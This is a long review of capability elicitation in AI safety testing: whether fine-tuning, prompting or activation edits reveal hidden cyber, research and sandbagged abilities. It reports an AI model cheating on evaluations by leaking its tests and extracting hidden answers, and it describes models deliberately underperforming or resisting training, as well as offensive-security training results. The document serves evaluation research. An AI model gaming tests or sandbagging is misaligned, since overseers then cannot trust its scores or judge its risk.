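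None of this invalidates the practical advice from Wei and colleagues, who recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. They also want separate assessments for targets that an attacker can reset and targets that change after each attempt. Their experiment left out reinforcement learning, web browsing and human help, so a real attacker could do more with the same model.

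### Later studies of security training

Other researchers have gained more from training, mostly on smaller models or narrower tasks. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an automated way to turn public capture-the-flag material into working practice environments. Open-weight models trained on 486 recorded attempts beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three benchmarks, and the 32-billion-parameter version approached Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024. The training material was produced partly with the help of solutions that people had published. An attacker could use those too, but Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded such outside help and trained on only 33 examples they had made themselves.

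*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists several more projects. In one, researchers had a language model simulate solutions to challenges, and training on those solutions raised scores on the same kind of benchmark by 13.1 percentage points. The paper also lists a family of "uncensored" offensive-security models, a recent version of which was trained on 1.7 million samples. That is far more than OpenAI's 264 challenges, although a sample may be only a question and an answer.

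The highest score is for a narrow skill, privilege escalation on Linux, in which someone with an ordinary account gains full control of the computer. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a model with only 4 billion parameters reached a 95.8% success rate after training on 1,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. This skill is close to ideal for training because computers can generate practice tasks in bulk and check the results automatically. Finding a way through an unfamiliar network is much harder to practise this way.

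Training also works for defensive analysis. *Minerva* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average scores of four open-weight models on 12 tests of threat intelligence, the work of identifying and classifying attacks and software flaws. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot learn from tasks the model never solves, so when the model kept failing, the researchers supplied the correct answer, had the model write out reasoning that led to it, and trained on the best of that reasoning. A similar approach might have helped gpt-oss on challenges it never solved, though a correct flag reveals much less about how to reach it than a correct label does.

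These results show that when the model starts out weak or the skill is easy to practise, security training can add far more than it added to gpt-oss. They don't show how much it would add to a strong general model on hard, varied tasks, which is the case that matters most for a release decision.

### Frontier models since gpt-oss

The models of 2025 are now a low standard in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, already found rapid progress. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

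Claude Mythos 5.1's results in September 2026 were far stronger. Anthropic gave the model crashes found in an older version of Firefox and asked it to develop them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's other defences absent. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it gained full control of the program in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic has also retired an earlier cyber benchmark that had become too easy for its models. The company still places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but reports that the model is getting closer to the higher one, which is for models that can carry out whole operations on their own and develop new kinds of attack.

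Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off and mentions no additional training on cyber tasks. To improve elicitation on ExploitBench, it had the testing software tell the model, in half of the runs, to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average number of stages completed rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Stopping too early was also a common problem for gpt-oss, and an automatic instruction to continue is far easier to set up than a training run.

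Developers have some reason to skip fine-tuning in cyber evaluations. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic thought that the model's cyber skill probably came from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. That fits OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, where the main obstacles were general ones. Also, when a model already succeeds in 98% of trials, fine-tuning can barely raise the score, and the developer hardly needs it to conclude that the model is dangerous.

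Skipping fine-tuning is harder to justify when evaluating open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that they are four to eight months behind closed models, and anyone who downloads one can train it on far more than 264 puzzles. A gain of a few points didn't change the decision about gpt-oss because it started far below the High threshold, but the same gain could move a model that starts just below the threshold past it.

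## How much does fine-tuning add on autonomous and AI research tasks?

Autonomy tests measure whether a model can complete long tasks with little or no supervision. Evaluators care most about AI research, because a model that could do it unaided might speed up the development of its own successors. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate here than in virology, because developers already train their commercial models to write code and use tools. A METR experiment from March 2024 is still a useful baseline. OpenAI's ordinary training had raised GPT-4's score on agent tasks from 5% to 30%, and METR's own improvements added another eight percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance.

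### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR wanted to know how much safety margin to add to a test score to allow for later improvements to a model. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families and kept them out of its own development work. The tasks included building a small web server, repairing a broken machine, and estimating a quantity without looking anything up. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, and coding and computer administration another 36%. Only one task, worth 1%, involved AI research, and it was a simple exercise in fine-tuning an image classifier.

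| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 with a basic program for running commands and code | 5 ± 2% |
| OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 with the same program | 30 ± 6% |
| The June 2023 release with METR's best tools and a reward model | 38 ± 6% |

The raw model had been trained only to predict text, so METR included an example of an agent at work in its prompt. By METR's count, OpenAI's further training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the stronger GPT-4.

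METR's work began with the June 2023 release. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and made the program more robust. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step and a reward model picked one. The reward model was a second copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The gain from all this was eight points, which METR reports as not statistically significant. The margins in the table are 95% intervals that METR got by resampling the tasks. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be

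√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points,

so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise than this. Still, an interval of that width is poor evidence that the improvements worked, and equally poor evidence that they could not have added ten or fifteen points.

The eight points also don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. METR trained only the model that judged the actions, not the one that proposed them, and it lists training on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques it left out. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, which allowed supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. *Resources*, METR's guide to its early evaluation materials, says that a team with the weights or a more flexible API could probably do significantly better.

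METR gives reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and sometimes kept a task family only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved some of it. This selection exaggerates differences between agents of about that level. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so a better prompt might have closed part of the 26-point gap.

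METR's estimates of the gain from elicitation may be too low because the tasks were not especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably already optimised GPT-4 for this kind of work, and tasks closer to real threats may leave more room for easy gains. METR's selection of techniques was also idiosyncratic. METR developed them on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overstated the gap between the two models, which makes the gain from elicitation look small by comparison.

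### Training a raw model and training a finished one

Testing the raw GPT-4 would have underestimated its potential as an agent by a factor of six. A raw model may have the knowledge needed to fix a server but still fail because it hasn't been trained to issue a command and use the result to choose the next step. METR therefore recommends training a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it.

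That advice matters more for a snapshot from partway through development than for a released model, which has already had such training. Helpful-only models are often such snapshots, and one that missed the later agent training could do much worse on long tasks than on short biology questions. Anthropic's choice to run its autonomy tests on the final Mythos model is therefore sensible, as long as the model doesn't refuse the work.

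METR tentatively concluded that dramatic further gains are not easy to get from a model that has already had competent agent training. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment is consistent with this, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning and gained almost nothing from training on 264 more puzzles. Weaker open models gained more from similar material.

But further training can add much more than a small outside team can. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so developers who kept training their models after 2024 evidently had plenty left to gain. METR's eight points are a rough guide to what a capable team with API access could do in 2024, but very little evidence of what a thief or an insider could do with a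 developer's training system.

### OpenAI's decision to leave out self-improvement

Wallace and colleagues left AI self-improvement out of their August 2025 gpt-oss study because they judged the model too far below the High capability threshold for a little extra training to matter. They state this in one sentence and report no experiment to support it.

It was a reasonable bet. If a model is far below a threshold, only an enormous gain would matter, so a rough estimate of the gain is good enough. The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in the cybersecurity tests would also limit it as an AI researcher. And however skilled the model is, someone who downloads it can't do much frontier research without the computing power to run experiments.

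The cybersecurity result is only indirect support, though. Contest puzzles may be poor practice for a project that lasts days, and training on longer programming or machine learning tasks might have corrected weaknesses that the puzzles didn't. OpenAI already had the training system, and programming tasks are among the easiest to grade automatically, so it could have run a small pilot to measure the effect instead of relying on judgement.

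Later developers cannot rely on the judgement that gpt-oss did not need testing, because it depended on how far gpt-oss was from the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. More elicitation could overturn Sol's rating but not Astra's. If Sol is near the threshold, the argument for not testing gpt-oss does not apply to it.

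### Do evaluators fine-tune at all?

Some people who worked on early capability tests expected fine-tuning to become routine. In a comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one of them recalls warning colleagues in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" without it. Nearly three years later, fine-tuning was still not the norm. According to the article, written by a former OpenAI employee, only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and there was little evidence that it had done so. The gpt-oss study is evidence that OpenAI tested such versions for biology and hacking, but not for autonomy.

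METR's main measure is now the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model is predicted to complete on 50% of attempts. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a testing procedure that takes at least a week or two and has no fine-tuning step. Staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose the scaffolding and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger test set and check that it didn't cheat and that its token budget was large enough.

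Access is part of the explanation. The table shows what METR had to work with in three evaluations.

| Model | Access to the model | Other help from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | API, including supervised fine-tuning | Computing credits and technical support |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | API to the final version and one without safeguards, with raw reasoning | A guide to OpenAI's scaffolding and answers to a questionnaire |
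| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | API with visible reasoning for 10 business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview |

Neither of the 2026 lists includes fine-tuning. Developers now tell METR far more about their models than they did in 2024, but METR apparently has less opportunity to change the models. Even if METR could fine-tune a model, ten business days would be a tight schedule for collecting training tasks, training the model and testing the result.

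A safety margin can partly substitute for the missing training. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a model's success rate falls by 15 points each time the task length doubles. An eight-point gain like METR's would then lengthen the time horizon by a factor of

2^(8/15) ≈ 1.45.

On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America, so the eight-point gain would equal roughly two months of general progress. A developer could allow for that without training anything. But the gain came mostly from tools and selection among actions, and fine-tuning by a well-equipped team could add much more.

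### When cheating matters more than elicitation

Even if METR had been able to fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have struggled to measure the effect. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

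METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. That interval is wide because little usable data remained for the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not at the Critical level for self-improvement.

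A scoring rule that changes the result more than twentyfold would obscure a gain the size of METR's in 2024. Fine-tuning could also make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the automatic check. A model that occasionally succeeds by exploiting the check may learn to do so more often, which would raise its score without improving its research ability. Evaluators who fine-tune for these tasks would therefore have to review both training and test runs for cheating. METR thinks the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

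### Spending more on each attempt

Evaluators now put much of the effort that might have gone into training into letting agents work for longer. In 2024, METR allowed GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task and found that their scores had levelled off by that point. Newer models can keep improving with much larger budgets, so a single score depends heavily on the token budget the evaluator sets.

In July 2026, METR proposed to measure this directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and behind on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500.

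METR then ran six agents starting from a record of 85.56 seconds, spending more than $10,000. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the top of that range, $3,000 spent on an agent produced about a 1.2% improvement, the same as $3,000 of human work. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR judged that the competition's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes from the best models.

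Computing for the agents' experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so an efficient setup would be considerably cheaper, but METR doubts that it would achieve a much larger speedup. One explanation, which METR has modelled, is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them, while people continue to find others. If that is right, a larger budget mostly helps an agent find more improvements of the kinds it can already find. Training might teach it to find new kinds, so a small gain from extra spending would not show that fine-tuning is useless.

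The developer may already have done that training. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT, and METR warns that such training would make the result unrepresentative. METR is less clear about the direction of the error. In one place it expects the expenditure horizon to come out too short, and in another it expects the agent's early progress to overstate its real usefulness. Either could happen, depending on whether the starting point already includes the improvements the agent remembers.

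### Skills that are hard to reward

Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models on a smaller-budget version of NanoGPT, but METR told Anthropic that this model's training, too, might have been optimised for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on two tests that demand more judgement: writing an open-ended research report and rating conceptual arguments.

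If Anthropic did train on tasks like NanoGPT, these results are an accidental test of transfer, and the skill carried over only in part. The test is imperfect because Mythos 5.1 also generally beat public models on the judgement tests, and nobody outside Anthropic has an otherwise identical version without the suspected training. A proper experiment would take two copies of one model, train one of them on long software and research tasks, and test both on kinds of work left out of the training. Some of that work would need human graders, since the training would raise scores on automatically scored tasks anyway.

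METR's results from November 2026 show a similar contrast. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America reports. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Fine-tuning is therefore least likely to help with research judgement, which models clearly lack. An attacker or evaluator who tried it would face the same difficulty and would probably have to pay experts for ratings or demonstrations.

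This is somewhat reassuring about full automation of research, but less so about acceleration, because a model can speed up a laboratory by doing the checkable parts of the work while people handle the parts that need judgement. METR expected Mythos 5.1 to accelerate researchers noticeably, even though it probably could not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

### Internal use as a test

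Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. It relies mainly on its staff's daily use of the model and on whether its overall research is moving faster. A model would meet Anthropic's threshold if it could fully replace the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

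Daily use is a reasonably good form of elicitation for this risk, because the company's researchers are among the people most able to get the most out of the model, they work on the real tasks, and they have a strong incentive to make it useful. But they could also train a specialised version, which observing the standard model in use would miss. The article on testing the most capable versions raises this possibility, and its author suspects that companies sometimes have such versions internally and leave them untested.

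Anthropic supplements staff impressions with CoBench, a test built from problems its engineers have solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at the time and has to find the root cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. It also scored slightly below the earlier Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget. Better prompting or a little fine-tuning might make it investigate for longer, though Anthropic doesn't think the shorter investigations lowered the score by much.

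Measures of acceleration are limited in a different way because they lag behind the models. In September, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace but acknowledged that it would struggle to detect a very recent change. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarises the result as a claim that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, which is the figure the company watches for. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

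## Does fine-tuning reveal abilities that prompting misses?

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. The clearest evidence comes from models in which researchers deliberately hid an ability. Training on a few good examples, sometimes just one, usually restored most of it. On ordinary models, the advantage of fine-tuning is much less consistent. Prompts, tools and repeated attempts have sometimes helped as much or more, and on one set of cyber tests, better elicitation raised a score from 5% to 100%.

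An experiment on an ordinary model can't fully settle the question, because nobody knows how much ability the model has. When biology training added a point or two to gpt-oss's scores, the model may have had little ability that prompting had missed, or the training may have been too poor to bring it out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know.

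### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

The idea depends on the difference between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. If a reasonable prompt exists but an evaluator doesn't know it, the ability is hidden from them. This can happen by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite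 earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

The definition excludes anything the model could do only after more training. Fine-tuning can raise a score either by bringing out an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. The difference matters when the concern is about users who can only write prompts, but hardly matters when the concern is about a thief who can train the stolen weights.

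To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the locked model therefore seems to be trying and makes a weak model's mistakes, which look less suspicious than refusals or gibberish. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Their main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

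The password gives researchers a ceiling that evaluators of ordinary models lack. They can then express the success of any elicitation method as the share of the gap it recovers:

share recovered = (after − locked) / (with password − locked).

Suppose a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 60%. Fine-tuning has then recovered (60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.8, or 80%, of the gap between the two original scores. This figure is less reliable when the gap is small. If the password adds five points, a two-point error in the score after fine-tuning changes the share recovered by 40 percentage points.

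### What a handful of examples can recover

On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice test needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

One worked problem is unlikely to have taught a model competition mathematics. The lock seems to make the model switch between two ways of answering, and training on a good example seems to switch it back. The results on transfer support this. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others completely, and training on code helped unlock mathematics in a model with locks on both. Training on one subject often unlocked others even when each had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied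 by subject.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, ended up better than Llama 7B but usually well short of the ceiling, however many examples the researchers used. A model trained on a weaker model's answers may learn to perform below its ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used example answers from an earlier Claude.

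Explaining faults in code was a partial exception. Even after training on good reference explanations, the model did clearly worse than it did with the password. The strong answers that the password unlocks had come from reinforcement learning, which worked better than imitating the references. When the researchers trained on those strong answers instead, the model came very close to its password score. Fine-tuning can therefore fall short because the examples are hard for the model to imitate, even if all of them are correct.

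Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism when the locked model's weak behaviour was good enough to start from. It did much worse in mathematics, because the 1-billion-parameter model that the locked model imitated hardly ever solved a problem. It failed when the locked model had learned to produce random text. Reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from, and if a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing none. Training first on a few mediocre examples and then switching to reinforcement learning often helped.

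### Would a naturally hidden ability come back as easily?

Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so a lock that researchers add at the end may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models trained from scratch to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the lock from the beginning, while others learned the task first and the lock later. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. That was still a small number of examples, but results from a model with 18 million parameters are weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger.

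On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, although those answers should have taught the model nothing useful. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any training partly undoes some locks.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability that is hidden naturally may behave differently:

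- A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password. In an ordinary model, whether an ability appears may depend on the context in far more complicated ways.
- The weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, so its attempts gave reinforcement learning something to work with. Real models may never make a useful attempt.
- The researchers had trained the strong behaviour directly, so it was probably more prominent inside the model than a skill it had picked up in passing.

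The last of these is the most relevant to ordinary evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their results are less informative about accidental failures to elicit an ability than about deliberate underperformance. Eliciting a virology skill that no developer trained for might take far more than one example.

In a slightly more realistic variation, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with unusual notation. A few good Spanish examples restored its performance, even though it had never seen a correct solution in that form during the locking. Models are sometimes worse in one language or format than another, so this result is more reassuring than one about a secret phrase.

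### Later attempts to recover hidden abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried a harder version with two competing teams. A red team trained five models, two of which secretly did worse than they could on some tests. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models.

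The blue team got mostly misleading results from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar, one of the underperforming models, improved less than some harmless models. Different models responded to different prompts, and some irrelevant prompts helped harmless models as much as sensible prompts did. An evaluator who tried only a few prompts would have had little idea whether a better one existed.

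Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task recovered the hidden performance of both underperforming models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar always ended up above its password score. Oak gained 35 points on a hacking test where the password added only 13, so the share recovered was about 270%. The share can exceed 100% because the password score is a known level of performance, not a maximum. Either the password had not brought out everything Oak could do, or the training taught it something new.

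Some of the improvements came from ordinary learning. Several models, including harmless ones, became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever snapshot scored best on the evaluation itself, so luck could have inflated the smaller gains, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points.

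Other kinds of training worked less well. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one usually helped with the others. Oak underperformed only on the hacking test, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance on that test. Oak's result is less encouraging than the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found. If an evaluator has good examples only for harmless science, training on them may not reveal a hidden weapons-related ability.

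Training the models to stop refusing did not recover any hidden performance either, and it lowered scores on most tasks. Earlier studies had some success with this method, though often with training data that was more similar to the tests. Taylor and colleagues' result matters for helpful-only models because it shows that a model can comply with every request and still give answers below its ability.

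The blue team didn't find Oak during the game because it ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. The demonstration worked when the researchers tried it afterwards. Fine-tuning takes the most engineering on long agent tasks, so a team with a deadline may well skip it for those tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning also seems more reliable than reinforcement learning when a model avoids succeeding at a task. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models trained to withhold good attempts resisted reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored the ability.

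### Recovering an ability without changing the weights

Editing a model's internal activity can recover hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was hiding its ability. At a few layers, they then set the part that differed to the value it had when the model was answering honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the performance gap between hiding ability and answering honestly, while fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Adding random noise to the weights, a method other researchers had proposed that needs less compute, recovered at most 3%.

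The edit requires examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues usually got these by using the password, and a version without it recovered only about 28%. The edit was also specific to how the model had been made to underperform. An edit derived from a model instructed to fail recovered nothing from a model trained to fail. Success with one kind of hidden ability is therefore poor evidence of success with another, including any kind that arises naturally.

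Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the performance gap in a model that had both a password lock and circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen topics. The password still unlocked nearly full performance, so the model still had the ability that fine-tuning failed to bring out.

The scoring method can also change the conclusion. Le and colleagues tested the internal edit on a circuit-broken model from an earlier study. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers. The multiple-choice shortcut in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* has the same weakness, since a model may favour the right letter without being able to write anything useful.

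### When examples in the prompt beat examples in training

In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. If this works as well as fine-tuning, the extra work of training is hard to justify. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and a new method of their own in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*.

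The new method targets attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers grouped heads that tended to be active together when a model answered honestly. When the model underperformed, the connections within these groups weakened. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the ability, and training a small adjustment to those heads recovered more.

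The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first four models were instructed to underperform on MMLU, and the last two were password-locked. The fine-tuning column gives averages over five runs. Where the study reports two forms of supervised fine-tuning, the column shows the better result.

| Model | Before elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Attention-head training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
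| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-base, locked | not given | 57.8 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-instruct, locked | not given | 51.4 | 21.5 | 51.6 |

Fine-tuning worked far better than few-shot prompting on Mistral-24B and Llama, but worse on Qwen and both locked models. On Mistral-24B, the few-shot examples lowered the score to 15.6%, when guessing would get about 25%. A model can score reliably below chance only if it can identify many of the correct answers and avoids them. The low score therefore suggested that the model had the ability, even though prompting failed to elicit the correct answers.

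Fine-tuning accuracy also varied widely between runs. On Qwen its standard deviation was 19 points, compared with 1.3 points for the attention-head method on the same test, so some fine-tuning runs may well have scored higher than prompting with examples. An evaluator who fine-tunes once and gets a low score may simply have had a bad run.

The results for the locked models seem to conflict with the near-complete recovery that Greenblatt, Le and their colleagues got from fine-tuning. The number of training examples may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise small training sets, with four and sixteen examples in one comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. How the models were locked probably matters too. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their MMLU model to keep answering badly even when the prompt contained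 a correct example, so few-shot prompting was unlikely to work on it. Few-shot prompting may work on models locked without that training.

The order reversed on the circuit-broken version of Mistral-base, where fine-tuning scored 58.4% and prompting with five examples scored 26.8%. Writing the opening words of the answer for the model scored higher still, at 60.8%, and required no training. No method scored highest on all of these models, so an evaluator who wants the highest score has to try several.

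### Measuring every improvement in training compute

All these experiments start with a model that performs below its ability. For ordinary models, the broadest comparison of improvement methods is still Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Different methods were tested on different benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not be equivalent to a ten-point gain on a quiz, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

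Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a new prompt, and a model of the same family would need a larger amount, *C′*, to reach that score without it. The prompt's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*, so a gain of 5 means that reaching the same score without the prompt would take five times as much training compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. Often they could establish only a minimum. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain was therefore more than 20. In other cases they estimated a value between two known points. One mathematics method added 8 percentage points, while 200 times as much compute had added 20. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm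 of compute, the method's gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The table shows some of their estimates. It lists training compute as a share of the compute used in the model's original training, and running compute relative to that of an ordinary answer.

| Method | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, with training to use them (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
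| Web browser, with training to use it | Long factual answers | about 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | Language understanding | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Several reasoning tests | about 9 or more | none | about 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding with search | Programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | Mathematics | over 67 | about 10% | unchanged |
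| Fine-tuning on the same papers | Science and technology | about 5 | about 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a model's own checked solutions | Coding puzzles | over 22 | about 0.04% | unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the typical gain is between 5 and 30. Gains from fine-tuning range from about 5 to well over 60, but fine-tuning does not stand out, because gains from prompting, tools and scaffolding mostly fall in the same range. The categories also overlap, since both tool examples needed fine-tuning before the model could use the tools.

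The gain from a method can vary greatly from test to test. Few-shot prompting raised scores by more than 26 points on one set of language tests and by about 2 on two others. On school-level word problems, fine-tuning on scientific papers raised scores by about 5 points and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised them by about 9, though the starting prompts may have differed. Fine-tuning on the papers helped far more on harder mathematics. One plausible reading is that prompting is enough when the model already has the knowledge and needs time to work through it, while training helps more when the material is specialised.

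Davidson and colleagues also describe a case where researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 as well as prompting it. A good prompt improved the model's instruction-following more than a 130-fold increase in model size would. Supervised fine-tuning then added a gain equivalent to more than a further 30-fold increase, and reinforcement learning added one equivalent to more than another 130-fold increase. However, human raters were judging the exact behaviour that the training was meant to produce, and the same training gave no gain on many standard language tests.

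The unit has other problems. People who invent a method tend to publish the tests on which it does well. A high figure may also mean only that extra compute does little to improve results on that test. Davidson and colleagues' formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning plus majority voting on hard mathematics, and they consider some of their estimates implausible. We also can't assume that combining two methods multiplies their gains.

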